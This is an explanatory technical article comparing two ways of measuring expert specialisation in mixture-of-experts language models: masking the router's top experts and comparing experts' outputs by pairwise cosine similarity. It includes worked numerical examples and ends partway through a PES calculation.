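# Measuring expert specialisation in mixture-of-experts language models: disabling experts versus comparing their outputs

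## What does it mean for an expert in a language model to be specialised?

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts text using only a small part of itself for each token (a word or a piece of one). Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a small learned function, the router, picks a few of them for each token. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the sparse form that language models now use. Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all have this design, as Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues note in *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026). The design is appealing because it adds parameters without adding much computation per token. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

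People often explain the success of mixture-of-experts models by saying that the experts specialise. Specialisation is desirable because, as *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) points out, if the router failed to send different inputs to different experts, the experts would end up as copies of one another and most of the parameters would be wasted. Researchers test for specialisation in two main ways. They disable the experts that a token would have used and measure how much worse the predictions get, or they run the experts on the same tokens and compare their outputs. The two methods measure different things, and both depend on details of the layer.

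### Inside the layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward network multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Each module adds its output to the token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

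A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with $N$ of them. The router stores one vector $e_i$ for each expert. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, write the layer as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp(u \cdot e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u \cdot e_j)}, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

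$$h = u + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u)$$

Here $u$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer and $h$ is the vector as it leaves. A softmax produces the scores $s_i$, which are positive and add up to 1. The gate value $g_i$ is the weight on expert $i$'s output. An expert whose gate value is zero does not have to run, which is how the layer saves computation.

For example, suppose a layer has four experts, $K = 2$, and a token with the vector $u = (2, 1)$. If the router's vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(1, -2)$ and $(-1, 1)$, their dot products with $u$ are 2, 1, 0 and −1, which the softmax converts to scores of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The router selects experts 1 and 2 because they have the two highest scores. If expert 1 outputs $(1, -1)$ and expert 2 outputs $(0, 2)$, the weighted sum is $0.644 \times (1, -1) + 0.237 \times (0, 2) = (0.644, -0.170)$, and adding it to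 the residual stream gives $h = (2.644, 0.830)$. Experts 3 and 4 contribute nothing, and their outputs for this token are unknown unless someone runs them deliberately.

Implementations differ in how they calculate the gate values. In the formula above, the selected experts keep the scores they had among all four experts, so the gate values in the example sum to 0.881. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* instead sets the other experts' scores to minus infinity before the softmax, and Falke and colleagues also normalise over the selected experts only. The gate values would then be 0.731 and 0.269. The choice matters when an experiment removes an expert, because it affects how much weight the replacements get.

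### Focused and non-overlapping knowledge

The usual definition of specialisation, from Dai and colleagues, is that each expert acquires "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". This definition sets two requirements, and Dai and colleagues describe a way that experts can fail to meet each one.

Knowledge hybridity is the mixing of unrelated kinds of knowledge in one expert's parameters, which leaves the expert without a focus. It occurs when a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, because the same expert must then process very different tokens. Knowledge redundancy is overlap between experts. Processing tokens sent to different experts may require some of the same knowledge, such as ordinary grammar, so several experts each learn their own copy of it.

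To remedy hybridity, they use fine-grained experts. They cut each expert into $m$ smaller ones by shrinking its hidden vector, and let the router choose $m$ times as many, so the parameter count and the amount of computation stay the same. The number of possible expert combinations grows, for example from 120 when the router chooses 2 experts out of 16 to 4,426,165,368 when it chooses 8 out of 64. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) measures how fine-grained experts are in the usual way, by granularity, which is the hidden width of an expert divided by that of an ordinary feed-forward network.

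Against redundancy they add shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router does. Common knowledge can collect there, and the routed experts, the ones that run only when the router picks them, no longer each need a copy. With shared experts the layer becomes

$$h = u + \sum_{i \in \text{shared}} \mathrm{FFN}_i(u) + \sum_{i \in \text{routed}} g_i \,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u).$$

Both devices are still in use. The test model in *DeepSeekMoE* had 1 shared expert and 63 routed experts per layer, with 7 routed experts active per token. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* has 1 shared expert and 384 routed experts, and activates 6 of the routed experts per token, or about 1.6 per cent of them. Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that activates 16 of its 896 experts.

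This argument is about what a design should encourage. A model with fine-grained and shared experts may predict text better for reasons other than specialisation, so a good benchmark score does not by itself show that the experts are focused or that their knowledge does not overlap.

### Why training spreads the tokens out

Without load balancing, routers tend to collapse, sending nearly all tokens to a handful of experts. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early on gets more training and improves, so the router sends it even more, and the other experts stay barely trained. Uneven traffic also slows the model when the experts sit on different processors, since the others must wait for the busiest one.

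The common cure is a load-balancing loss, an extra term that training minimises along with the prediction error. *Switch Transformers* (2021) set the pattern for it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of all selections in a batch that went to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average of the score $s_i$ over the batch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With four experts and $K = 2$, perfectly even routing makes $N \sum f_i P_i$ equal to 1. If every token goes to the same two experts and they hold all the probability, it equals 2. The counts $f_i$ have no useful gradient, so training acts through $P_i$ and lowers the scores of the experts that are currently busy. *Switch Transformers* settled on $\alpha = 0.01$ after trying values from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Dai and colleagues used 0.01 for their small model but 0.001 for a 16-billion-parameter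 one, where they found that a stronger push hurt performance.

A newer method balances the load without changing the prediction objective. It adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score when the router picks its top $K$, and after each step it raises the bias for under-used experts and lowers it for over-used ones. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as $b_i \leftarrow b_i + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\bar{n} - n_i)$, where $n_i$ is the expert's load, $\bar{n}$ is the average load and $\eta$ is the step size. *DeepSeek-V4* combines this with a very weak balancing loss (weight 0.0001) that prevents extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text.

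Balancing the load across experts can conflict with specialisation. If training balances the load within a single Thai article, for example, the loss spreads closely related tokens over all the experts. Falke and colleagues observed this conflict in small models trained on Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. When they balanced over single sequences, weaker balancing led experts to draw more of their tokens from one language, but the experts were used less evenly. Balancing over many sequences at once greatly reduced this trade-off, and mattered more than the choice of balancing method. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, argue that pressure towards uniform routing also makes several experts learn the same thing. An even spread of tokens therefore doesn't show that the experts have divided the work sensibly.

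### Loss, perplexity and cosine similarity

The experiments that disable experts measure loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, across positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Suppose those probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at three positions. Their negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, so the loss is 1.386. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which here is 4. A model would get the same perplexity if it always split its probability equally among four tokens, including the actual next one.

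Meaningful differences in loss can be numerically small. On the Pile, a public text collection used as a standard test, Dai and colleagues measured a loss of 2.060 for a dense model (one with ordinary feed-forward networks) and 1.808 for their mixture-of-experts model, equivalent to a fall in perplexity from about 7.8 to 6.1. The mixture-of-experts model has ten times as many parameters (2.0 billion against 0.2 billion) and activates about 1.5 times as many per token (0.3 billion against 0.2 billion). Changing the number of shared experts from 1 to 2 to 4 gave losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811, which they treat as no real difference.

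Comparisons of outputs use cosine similarity instead. For two vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. In the four-expert example, the outputs $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 2)$ have a cosine similarity of −0.71. The value does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling an expert's output or scaling it by its gate value leaves it unchanged. Cosine similarity therefore does not measure how strongly an expert acts on the residual stream.

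### Four properties under one word

Nobody can read an expert's knowledge directly from its weights, so the definition in *DeepSeekMoE* needs an observable proxy for that knowledge. Researchers use at least four such proxies and usually call them all "specialisation".

Routing selectivity means that the router sends an expert an unusual selection of tokens. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) measures this by sorting the vocabulary into clusters and comparing the mix of clusters that reaches one expert with the average mix for its layer. An expert can be very selective without computing anything different from other experts. If two experts had identical weights and the router sent French to one and German to the other, both would be selective, but they would produce the same output for any given token.

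An expert is irreplaceable if no other expert can do what it does, so the loss rises when it is disabled. An irreplaceable expert need not be selective. Suppose that an expert receives a tenth of all tokens, with code, prose and mathematics in the same proportions as in the whole text, and that it alone has learned to cancel an oversized number in the residual stream that would disrupt later layers. Disabling this expert would break the model even though the expert is not selective.

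Output difference means that, given the same token, an expert produces a vector pointing in a different direction from the other experts' vectors. An expert can differ in this way without affecting the model's predictions. For example, if it writes only into a direction that no later layer uses, its cosine similarity with every other expert could be zero, but deleting it would not change any prediction.

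Nameability, finally, means that a person can state in a phrase what the expert does. This is probably what most readers have in mind when they hear of a "medical expert" or a "Python expert". Two experts that both close quotation marks would be easy to name, but each could replace the other. The reverse case may matter more. An expert could handle Thai verbs, semicolons in Java and dates in obituaries, and be the only one in its layer to handle any of them. It would be selective and irreplaceable, but no single phrase would describe it. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that most real experts are like this, each covering a scattered collection of fine-grained features. Such an expert meets the non-overlapping half of the definition in *DeepSeekMoE* but not the focused half. There is little reason to expect nameable experts by default, since *The Myth of Expert Specialization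 in MoEs* concludes that a router's way of grouping tokens need not match human categories unless a training objective encourages it.

These properties can occur together. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports on very small transformers trained on an arithmetic task with two kinds of operation, +7 and +1. In one training run, a single expert received 88 per cent of the +7 tokens. Across five runs, removing the expert that received the most +7 tokens cut accuracy on +7 by an average of 38 percentage points, and accuracy on +1 by only 6. Here the expert was both selective and hard to replace, and its function was easy to name. But the strength of the routing pattern varied widely between runs, and on a second task, modular addition, routing was unrelated to the structure of the input. These results are weak evidence that an expert with one of these properties will also have the others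 in a model with hundreds of experts per layer.

Each of the two kinds of measurement addresses one of the four meanings of specialisation. The masking test bars each token's highest-scored experts and lets the router choose from the rest, which tests whether the barred experts are irreplaceable. Pairwise Expert Similarity measures how much experts' outputs differ, by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of experts in a layer. Neither method involves recording which tokens an expert receives or having a person try to say what the expert is for.

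Falke and colleagues list several earlier measures of specialisation, including both of those discussed here, and find that none is widely accepted. They propose routing purity, which is the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from a single domain, averaged over all experts. It captures selectivity but needs text whose domains are known and clearly separate, so they trained on eight scripts rather than an ordinary mix of training data.

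## How does disabling the top experts measure specialisation?

Dai and colleagues ran the masking test to support their claim that the routed experts in their own design, DeepSeekMoE, overlap less than those of earlier designs. If several experts in a layer hold the same knowledge, disabling one should do little harm, because the router can send tokens to another.

### The test step by step

The test uses a trained model and leaves its weights unchanged. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores all the routed experts for a token as usual. The experimenter disables a fixed share of them, called the masking ratio, starting with the highest-scoring, and the router selects its top $K$ from the rest. The same number of experts run as before, so the amount of computation stays the same. The experimenter then measures the model's average next-token prediction loss on a test text. Repeating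 this with larger shares gives a curve of loss against the masking ratio.

In symbols, let $\rho$ be the masking ratio, $N_r$ the number of routed experts, and $M$ the set of the $\rho N_r$ experts with the highest scores for a given token. The gate values become

$$g_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } i \notin M \text{ and } s_i \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest scores outside } M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

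and the result is the rise in loss, $\Delta L(\rho) = L(\rho) - L(0)$. The set $M$ differs from token to token, so no expert disappears from the model altogether. An expert that the test bars for one token can serve as a substitute for another. The test therefore gives one number for the whole model at each ratio and does not show which experts are hard to replace. Omi and colleagues gave this kind of coarseness, along with the cost of testing many experts, as a reason for not dropping experts at all.

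Dai and colleagues needed a comparison model with the same loss as DeepSeekMoE before masking. They chose GShard, an earlier design that sends each token to 2 of 16 full-sized experts and has no shared expert. With as many parameters as DeepSeekMoE, GShard had too high a loss on the Pile, 1.867, so they used GShard×1.5, a version with experts one and a half times as large.

| | GShard×1.5 | DeepSeekMoE |
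|---|---|---|
| Shared experts | 0 | 1 |
| Routed experts | 16 | 63 |
| Routed experts active per token | 2 | 7 |
| Expert size (ordinary feed-forward network = 1) | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Expert parameters | 2.83 billion | 1.89 billion |
| Expert parameters active per token | 0.35 billion | 0.24 billion |
| Pile loss without masking | 1.808 | 1.808 |

The DeepSeekMoE paper presents the masking results as a plot, with no table of values. Masking raises DeepSeekMoE's loss more than GShard×1.5's, and the paper concludes that DeepSeekMoE's routed experts are less redundant. *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025), which builds on the same architecture, describes the harm in this test as already significant when one sixteenth of the experts are masked.

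Two other tests accompany this one. In the first, Dai and colleagues disabled DeepSeekMoE's shared expert and activated one more routed expert instead. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which raises perplexity from about 6.1 to 11.2. They infer that the shared expert holds basic knowledge that the routed experts lack.

The other test reduced the number of active routed experts from 7 to as few as 3. With 4 active, the loss was still comparable to that of the ordinary GShard. A new model trained from scratch with only 3 active routed experts also outperformed GShard, despite having half as many active expert parameters. The paper concludes that the model needs fewer experts to find the knowledge a token requires.

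Reducing the number of active experts removes the router's lowest choices, whereas masking removes its highest. If dropping three of the seven raises the loss only from 1.808 to about 1.867, the last few choices must be fairly easy to do without. *MoE Lens* (2026) reports a similar result in a DeepSeekMoE model with 6 active routed experts, where keeping only the one with the largest gate value raised perplexity moderately. The irreplaceable experts in these layers seem to be mostly the router's first choice or first few. The claim by Dai and colleagues that "each routed expert is more irreplaceable" is probably too broad.

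### What a masking ratio removes

A masking ratio is a share of all the routed experts, but its effect on a token depends on how many of that token's chosen experts are disabled. At a ratio of one sixteenth, GShard loses 1 of its 16 experts, which is half of the 2 that would have run. DeepSeekMoE loses about 4 of its 63 routed experts (63/16 ≈ 3.9), all from the 7 that would have run. Its shared expert stays active and is the same size as the routed ones, so DeepSeekMoE loses about 4 of its 8 active experts. Both models therefore lose about half of their active expert parameters, which makes the comparison fairly even at this ratio.

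Disabling the top-ranked eighth of the routed experts removes 2 experts in GShard and about 8 in DeepSeekMoE, so both models lose every routed expert they would have used for a token. Higher ratios only push the token further down the router's ranking.

The same ratio means something quite different in newer models. DeepSeek-R1, the model that *Mixture of Tunable Experts* modifies, activates 8 of the 256 routed experts in each layer for each token. One sixteenth of 256 is 16, twice the number the model activates.

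| Model | Active / routed | Barred at 1/16 | Ranks that run instead | Barred at 1/8 | Ranks that run instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard×1.5 | 2 / 16 | 1 | 2–3 | 2 | 3–4 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 7 / 63 | about 4 | 5–11 | about 8 | 9–15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 / 256 | 16 | 17–24 | 32 | 33–40 |

The largest DeepSeek-V4 model uses 6 of its 384 routed experts at a time, so disabling one sixteenth of the routed experts would remove 24, four times the number in use. Comparing models at a fixed ratio therefore makes the sparser ones look more sensitive, whether or not their experts are more distinct. Disabling the same share of the chosen experts in each model would be better.

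### From a larger rise in loss to less redundancy

We can conclude that DeepSeekMoE is less redundant only if its loss rises more because the replacement experts cannot do the disabled experts' work. Several other things could make the loss rise more in one model than in another.

Both models start at a loss of 1.808, but GShard×1.5 needed 50% more expert parameters to match it. A model that needs more parameters to reach the same loss is presumably using some of them redundantly, so there is reason to expect Dai and colleagues' result even before masking any experts. The models also differ in the number and size of their experts and in whether they have a shared expert, and the test cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

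#### Substitutes that never practised

During training, an expert learns from a token only if the router selects it. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* that the gradient of the loss with respect to the router score is exactly zero for every unselected expert. An unselected expert's output isn't used in the calculation, so its weights get no signal from that token either. A substitute expert in the masking test therefore has to process the kinds of tokens that the router usually sent to other experts during training.

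When an expert is disabled, its substitute can fail in two ways. It may lack the relevant knowledge and add nothing useful, or it may output a harmful vector because the input is unlike those it was trained on. Only the first kind of failure is evidence that the disabled expert held knowledge the others lacked. This is true even if, as one could argue, experts specialise by being trained on different inputs, so that an expert trained only on French has knowledge only of French.

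Experiments on single layers suggest that other high-scoring experts often work quite well in place of the router's choice. Yoon and colleagues used correct solutions to competition mathematics problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that activates 8 of 128 experts. For each token, they compared the router's choice at the last layer with 32 other sets of 8 experts, drawn at random from the 32 highest-scored experts, with higher scores favoured. On 78.7 per cent of tokens, the other sets gave the correct next token an average probability above 90 per cent. On these tokens, the router's set gave it 99.6 per cent and the best of all the sets gave it 99.8, so the choice of experts hardly mattered. On the hardest 6.9 per cent of tokens, the router's set gave 40.2 per cent and the best set 60.6. The router's set was the best of the 33 on only 0.8 per cent of these hardest tokens, less often than a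 set picked at random from the 33 would be.

The gap on hard tokens comes partly from choosing the best of many sets of experts in hindsight. Even so, the router does not always rank the expert with the most relevant knowledge first, and disabling the top-ranked expert could lower the loss on some tokens.

Substitutes do less well when they replace the top-ranked expert. *HDA-MoE* (2026) swapped one selected expert at a time for one ranked just below the cut, and compared the layer's combined output before and after. Across four models, the average cosine similarity was 0.949 when the swap left the top-ranked expert in place, but replacing that expert changed the output more. Part of the reason may be that an expert with a small gate value can't change the sum much, whatever it outputs. The masking test always starts with the top-ranked expert, so it applies the swap that changes the output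 most.

#### Gate values that shrink

DeepSeekMoE does not rescale the selected experts' gate values to add up to 1, so when the test disables the highest-scoring experts, their replacements may have much smaller weights.

The layer in the previous section had four experts with scores 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, and $K = 2$. Suppose all four experts are exact copies that output the same vector $v$. Without masking, the layer adds $(0.644 + 0.237)\,v = 0.881v$ to the residual stream. With expert 1 masked, the router picks experts 2 and 3, and the layer adds $(0.237 + 0.087)\,v = 0.324v$, which is 37 per cent of the original length. Later layers were trained on the full-sized update, so the loss could rise even though the experts are interchangeable.

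The size of the effect depends on a detail of the implementation.

| How the layer computes gate values | Sum before masking | Sum with expert 1 barred |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all experts, then drop the barred one | 0.881 | 0.324 |
| Softmax over all experts except the barred one | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Softmax over the selected experts only | 1 | 1 |

Dai and colleagues do not specify whether they recomputed the softmax after masking. They use the same unscaled formula for the conventional layer as for their own, so any shrinkage in the gate values would affect both models, but the amount would depend on how sharply each router favours its top choices. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that Qwen3 rescales its gate values while DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE do not. A masking comparison between Qwen3 and DeepSeekMoE would therefore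 reflect this difference in scaling as well as any difference in redundancy.

This problem is worse in the test on the shared expert. A shared expert's output enters the sum with a weight of 1. The extra routed expert that replaced it ranked eighth, and the eighth-highest of a set of scores that add up to 1 cannot exceed one eighth. Even a perfect copy of the shared expert would therefore have contributed at most an eighth of what the original did. The jump to 2.414 shows that the model depends heavily on its shared expert, but it is weak evidence that no routed expert has the same knowledge.

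#### Errors that build up from layer to layer

The masking test disables the top experts in every mixture-of-experts layer. The first masked layer therefore outputs a vector that differs from those in training. The next router scores this altered vector and may rank the experts differently, and the test then disables the top-ranked experts there too. By the ninth layer, the input may be far from normal.

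Small differences between models could grow large in this way. If masking one layer multiplied perplexity by 1.1 and the effects multiplied across layers, masking nine layers would multiply it by 2.4. At 1.2 per layer, the total would be 5.2. It is unclear whether real errors build up like this, and Yoon and colleagues leave open whether changes at several layers compound or cancel. Intervening at one layer can have a mild effect. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), removing 7 of the 8 active experts from a single early or middle layer of the open model OLMoE raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. A steep curve under masking may therefore reflect how a model amplifies errors as much as how distinct its experts are.

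#### A shared expert that the test leaves alone

The masking test leaves DeepSeekMoE's shared expert active, but GShard×1.5 has no shared expert. Li and colleagues studied the effect of shared experts by comparing pairs of models matched in data and configuration. Each model has 66 experts per layer and activates 8 of them. In one model of each pair, 2 of those 8 are shared, and in the other none are. When they replaced the router's choices at one layer with random ones, perplexity rose much less in the model with shared experts, at least in the early and middle layers. The shared experts supplied so much of the output that the choice of routed experts mattered less.

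A shared expert should therefore make DeepSeekMoE look less sensitive to masking. It still came out more sensitive, which strengthens Dai and colleagues' case. The other possible distortions, shrinking gate values and the build-up of errors, could push the result either way.

### Replacing an expert versus removing it

The masking test re-routes tokens so that another expert takes the barred expert's place. It therefore measures how well the model performs with the substitutes it gets. Zero ablation removes an expert's output without replacing it, so it measures how much the model relies on that expert. This reliance can be high even if an identical copy of the expert sits unused in the same layer.

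Li and colleagues used zero ablation on single experts at three points in training. At each point, removing a shared expert raised perplexity far more than removing a routed one. This shows where the model's performance comes from, but it doesn't measure overlap between experts, because no other expert could replace the removed one.

Together, the two interventions could measure redundancy more directly. Let $\Delta L_{\text{zero}}$ be the rise in loss when the chosen experts contribute nothing and $\Delta L_{\text{swap}}$ the rise when substitutes run in their place. The share of the damage that the substitutes repair is

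$$R = 1 - \frac{\Delta L_{\text{swap}}}{\Delta L_{\text{zero}}}.$$

If zero ablation raises the loss by 0.4 and re-routing raises it by 0.1, the substitutes remove three quarters of the increase ($R = 0.75$), and the barred experts were largely redundant. If $R$ is near 0, the substitutes add nothing, as one would expect if the barred experts had knowledge of their own. If $R$ is negative, the loss is higher with the substitutes than with no replacement, and at least part of it comes from harmful outputs rather than missing knowledge. Dai and colleagues report only the re-routing result for the routed experts, so their curve cannot distinguish the last two cases.

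### The same damage counted as a defect

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CartesianMoE*, ran nearly the same test and drew the opposite conclusion. They worried that experts in ordinary models share too little knowledge, so a small change in routing can upset the output. Their design replaces each mixture-of-experts layer with two smaller layers in a row, each with 16 half-sized experts. A token passes through experts in both layers, so each expert in one layer combines with many experts in the other. This is meant to spread knowledge across groups of experts.

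In one test of "routing robustness", the highest-scored expert for each token is barred, the router chooses its top $K$ from the rest, and perplexity is measured on the Pile. The models tested have about 2.9 billion parameters and 12 mixture-of-experts layers. The last column of the table gives the rise in loss, calculated from their perplexities.

| Model | Shared expert | Routed experts per token | Perplexity | Perplexity with top expert barred | Rise in loss |
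|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMoE-Share | yes | 2 | 6.13 | 7,568.85 | 7.12 |
| Fine-grained Routing | yes | 4 (half-sized) | 6.16 | 3,095.44 | 6.22 |
| SMoE-Top3 | no | 3 | 6.18 | 847.46 | 4.92 |
| TopP Routing | yes | varies | 6.14 | 84.42 | 2.62 |
| CartesianMoE | yes | 2 + 2 (half-sized) | 6.08 | 27.72 | 1.52 |

Dai and colleagues' reasoning implies that CartesianMoE has the most redundant experts in this table and SMoE-Share the most specialised. Su and colleagues present CartesianMoE's small rise as an advantage, and the model also has the best perplexity when no experts are disabled. Neither group misreports its result, because a large rise in loss under masking can count as good specialisation or poor robustness, depending on what the researchers hoped to find.

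The comparison is not quite even. In CartesianMoE, Su and colleagues masked the top expert in only one of the two halves of each layer, chosen at random, so the other half kept its top expert. TopP Routing may also have an advantage, because it activates experts until their scores add up to 0.4 and so may replace a disabled top expert with several others.

The other three rows are a partial check on Dai and colleagues' finding. Like GShard, SMoE-Top3 has full-sized experts and no shared expert, while Fine-grained Routing uses the recipe from *DeepSeekMoE*. Fine-grained Routing is more sensitive than SMoE-Top3, which matches the original test. But SMoE-Share, which has full-sized experts and a shared expert, is more sensitive than either, so smaller experts evidently do not make a model more sensitive in every comparison. The shared expert also did not protect SMoE-Share, whereas Li and colleagues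 found that shared experts were protective when they changed one layer at a time.

Most of the damage from masking must come from layers receiving inputs they cannot handle, rather than from lost knowledge. Su and colleagues trained a dense model with the same width and depth, which has no experts to specialise and reaches a perplexity of 6.95. If masking removed only what SMoE-Share gained from having many experts, its perplexity should rise to roughly that level, an increase in loss of about 0.13. The loss actually rose by 7.12. The comparison is rough, because the dense model's layers trained together without interruption. Still, the masked model's perplexity of 7,569 is about what a model would get by guessing evenly among 7,569 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

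The shared-expert test in *DeepSeekMoE* shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The model's loss in that test was 2.414, well above the 2.060 of the small dense model that Dai and colleagues trained on the same data.

### More concentrated routing with less damage

In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) found that specialisation and sensitivity to re-routing moved in opposite directions. The two should rise and fall together if sensitivity were a good measure of specialisation. In their PathMoE design, each block of four consecutive layers shares a router. The token's vector changes only gradually from layer to layer, so the router tends to make similar choices throughout a block.

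They measured specialisation by routing entropy. Expert 3 in one layer has no natural connection to expert 3 in the next, so they first matched experts across layers by how often the same tokens were routed to them. They then calculated how widely each token's routing was spread over the matched experts. The entropy is low when a token is repeatedly routed to the same few. By the last of 24 layers, PathMoE's entropy was 11 per cent lower than that of a model with a separate router in each layer.

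Gu and colleagues then shuffled the experts' index numbers at random, so that tokens went to arbitrary experts instead of the ones the router had picked. With every layer shuffled, perplexity rose by 237 per cent in PathMoE and by 5,328 per cent in the ordinary model. (The paper's text prints the second figure as 5.328, but its claim that PathMoE is 22.5 times as robust implies 5,328.) They conclude that PathMoE does not rely on "fragile per-layer specializations".

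This is good evidence that concentrated routing need not make a model fragile. It does not directly refute Dai and colleagues, because routing entropy describes where tokens go, not what the experts can do. PathMoE's experts might be highly selective and still overlap in function, in which case it would be right to interpret the masking result as a sign of redundancy. The shared router also may not be the only cause of the gap, because the ordinary model was trained with a load-balancing loss and PathMoE was not.

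In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) changed the training objective but not the architecture. They observed that experts the router seldom ranks first get less useful training, which makes an occasional routing mistake harmful. Their method keeps a running estimate of each expert's loss by attributing a token's loss to the experts that processed it, in proportion to their gate values and the lengths of their output vectors. Training then puts extra weight on the losses of the worst-performing experts.

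Their misrouting test replaces a token's chosen experts with ones from the middle of the router's ranking. In a model with 32 experts per layer, this raised the loss from 3.187 to 7.249 with ordinary training and from 3.182 to 7.071 with their method. The rise was therefore 4.3 per cent smaller with their method (3.89 compared with 4.06), even though the link between experts and subject domains was stronger. The mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing the expert reveals about the domain, was 12.9 per cent higher, and the experts' performance advantage on their preferred domain was 30.2 per cent higher.

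The gain in robustness is small, and both models are close to useless under misrouting, with perplexities above 1,000. But in this experiment the experts became more closely tied to domains while the substitutes also became more capable. Improving the substitutes lowers the masking curve without necessarily making any expert less specialised.

There is still a theoretical reason to expect some connection between specialisation and fragility. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) analyses a simplified mixture mathematically and concludes that specialised experts do well when the routing is right and can do harm when it fails badly. So specialisation can cause fragility. The masking test relies on the reverse inference, from fragility to specialisation, which is valid only if nothing else makes a model fragile. For example, two experts that the router nearly always selects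 together might each write a large vector that the other cancels out. Disabling one of them would ruin the output even if neither held any significant knowledge.

### Telling specialisation from fragility

Some of the necessary controls are easy to add. Giving each substitute the gate value of the expert it replaces would rule out shrinkage. To measure how far errors build up, researchers could mask one layer at a time and compare the sum of the resulting rises with the rise from masking all layers together. Controlling for shared experts requires a matched pair of models, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, because disabling the shared expert during the test would itself cause large damage.

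A random baseline would also help. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) provides an example in its study of how routing changes when researchers merge several models' weights into one. It compares the merged model's choice of experts with the original choice on the same input. The two sets' combined outputs were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.896 to 0.976, even though the experts that entered and left had outputs almost at right angles. To check that the similarity did not come only from the experts shared by both sets, the study compared the original choice with 32 random ones that had the same number of experts, the same overlap with the merged model's choice and the same gate values. The cosine was 0.112 to 0.147 higher for the original choice than for the random ones.

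A masking test could use random sets in the same way. If the router's next-best experts do no better than random ones with equal weights, its ranking carries no information about which experts can substitute for which. Another check adds random noise to the layer's output, scaled to match the change that masking causes. If this noise raises the loss just as much, the masking result shows only that the model tolerates disturbance poorly.

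The most informative control is probably to break the loss down by type of text. Disabling an expert with focused knowledge of Python should raise the loss mainly on Python, whereas a fragile model should get worse on everything. This requires disabling the same experts for every token, rather than whichever rank highest for each one. *Sparsity Moves Computation* reports a clear result of this kind in small arithmetic transformers, where removing the busiest expert for one operation hurt that operation far more than the other. Dai and colleagues and Su and colleagues report only a single average over the Pile from their masking tests, which cannot show whether the damage is concentrated in one type of text.

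## How does pairwise expert similarity work?

Pairwise Expert Similarity (PES) measures how closely the outputs of a layer's experts point in the same direction when they all process the same token. It runs every expert in the layer, including those the router did not pick, and disables none. Omi and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a replacement for tests that drop experts. They suspected that the usual load-balancing loss makes experts redundant, and they wanted a score they could compute for every layer at many points during training.

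### The calculation

For a layer with $N$ experts and a token vector $x$, the score is

$$C(x) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos\big(f_i(x), f_j(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{PES} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} C(x)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $B$ is a batch of tokens. A layer has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of experts, so $C(x)$ is the mean cosine similarity for one token, and PES is the average of that mean over the batch. Omi and colleagues interpret a lower score as more diverse experts with less redundancy.

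Suppose a layer has three experts, which output $(3, 4)$, $(4, 3)$ and $(-8, 6)$ for the first token. The lengths of these vectors are 5, 5 and 10. The dot product of the first two is 24, and dividing it by the product of their lengths, $5 \times 5$, gives a cosine of 0.96. The first and third have a dot product of 0 and a cosine of 0, and the second and third have a dot product of −14 and a cosine of −0.28. For a second token, the experts output $(1, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$.

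| Pair of experts | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.28 | 0.8 |
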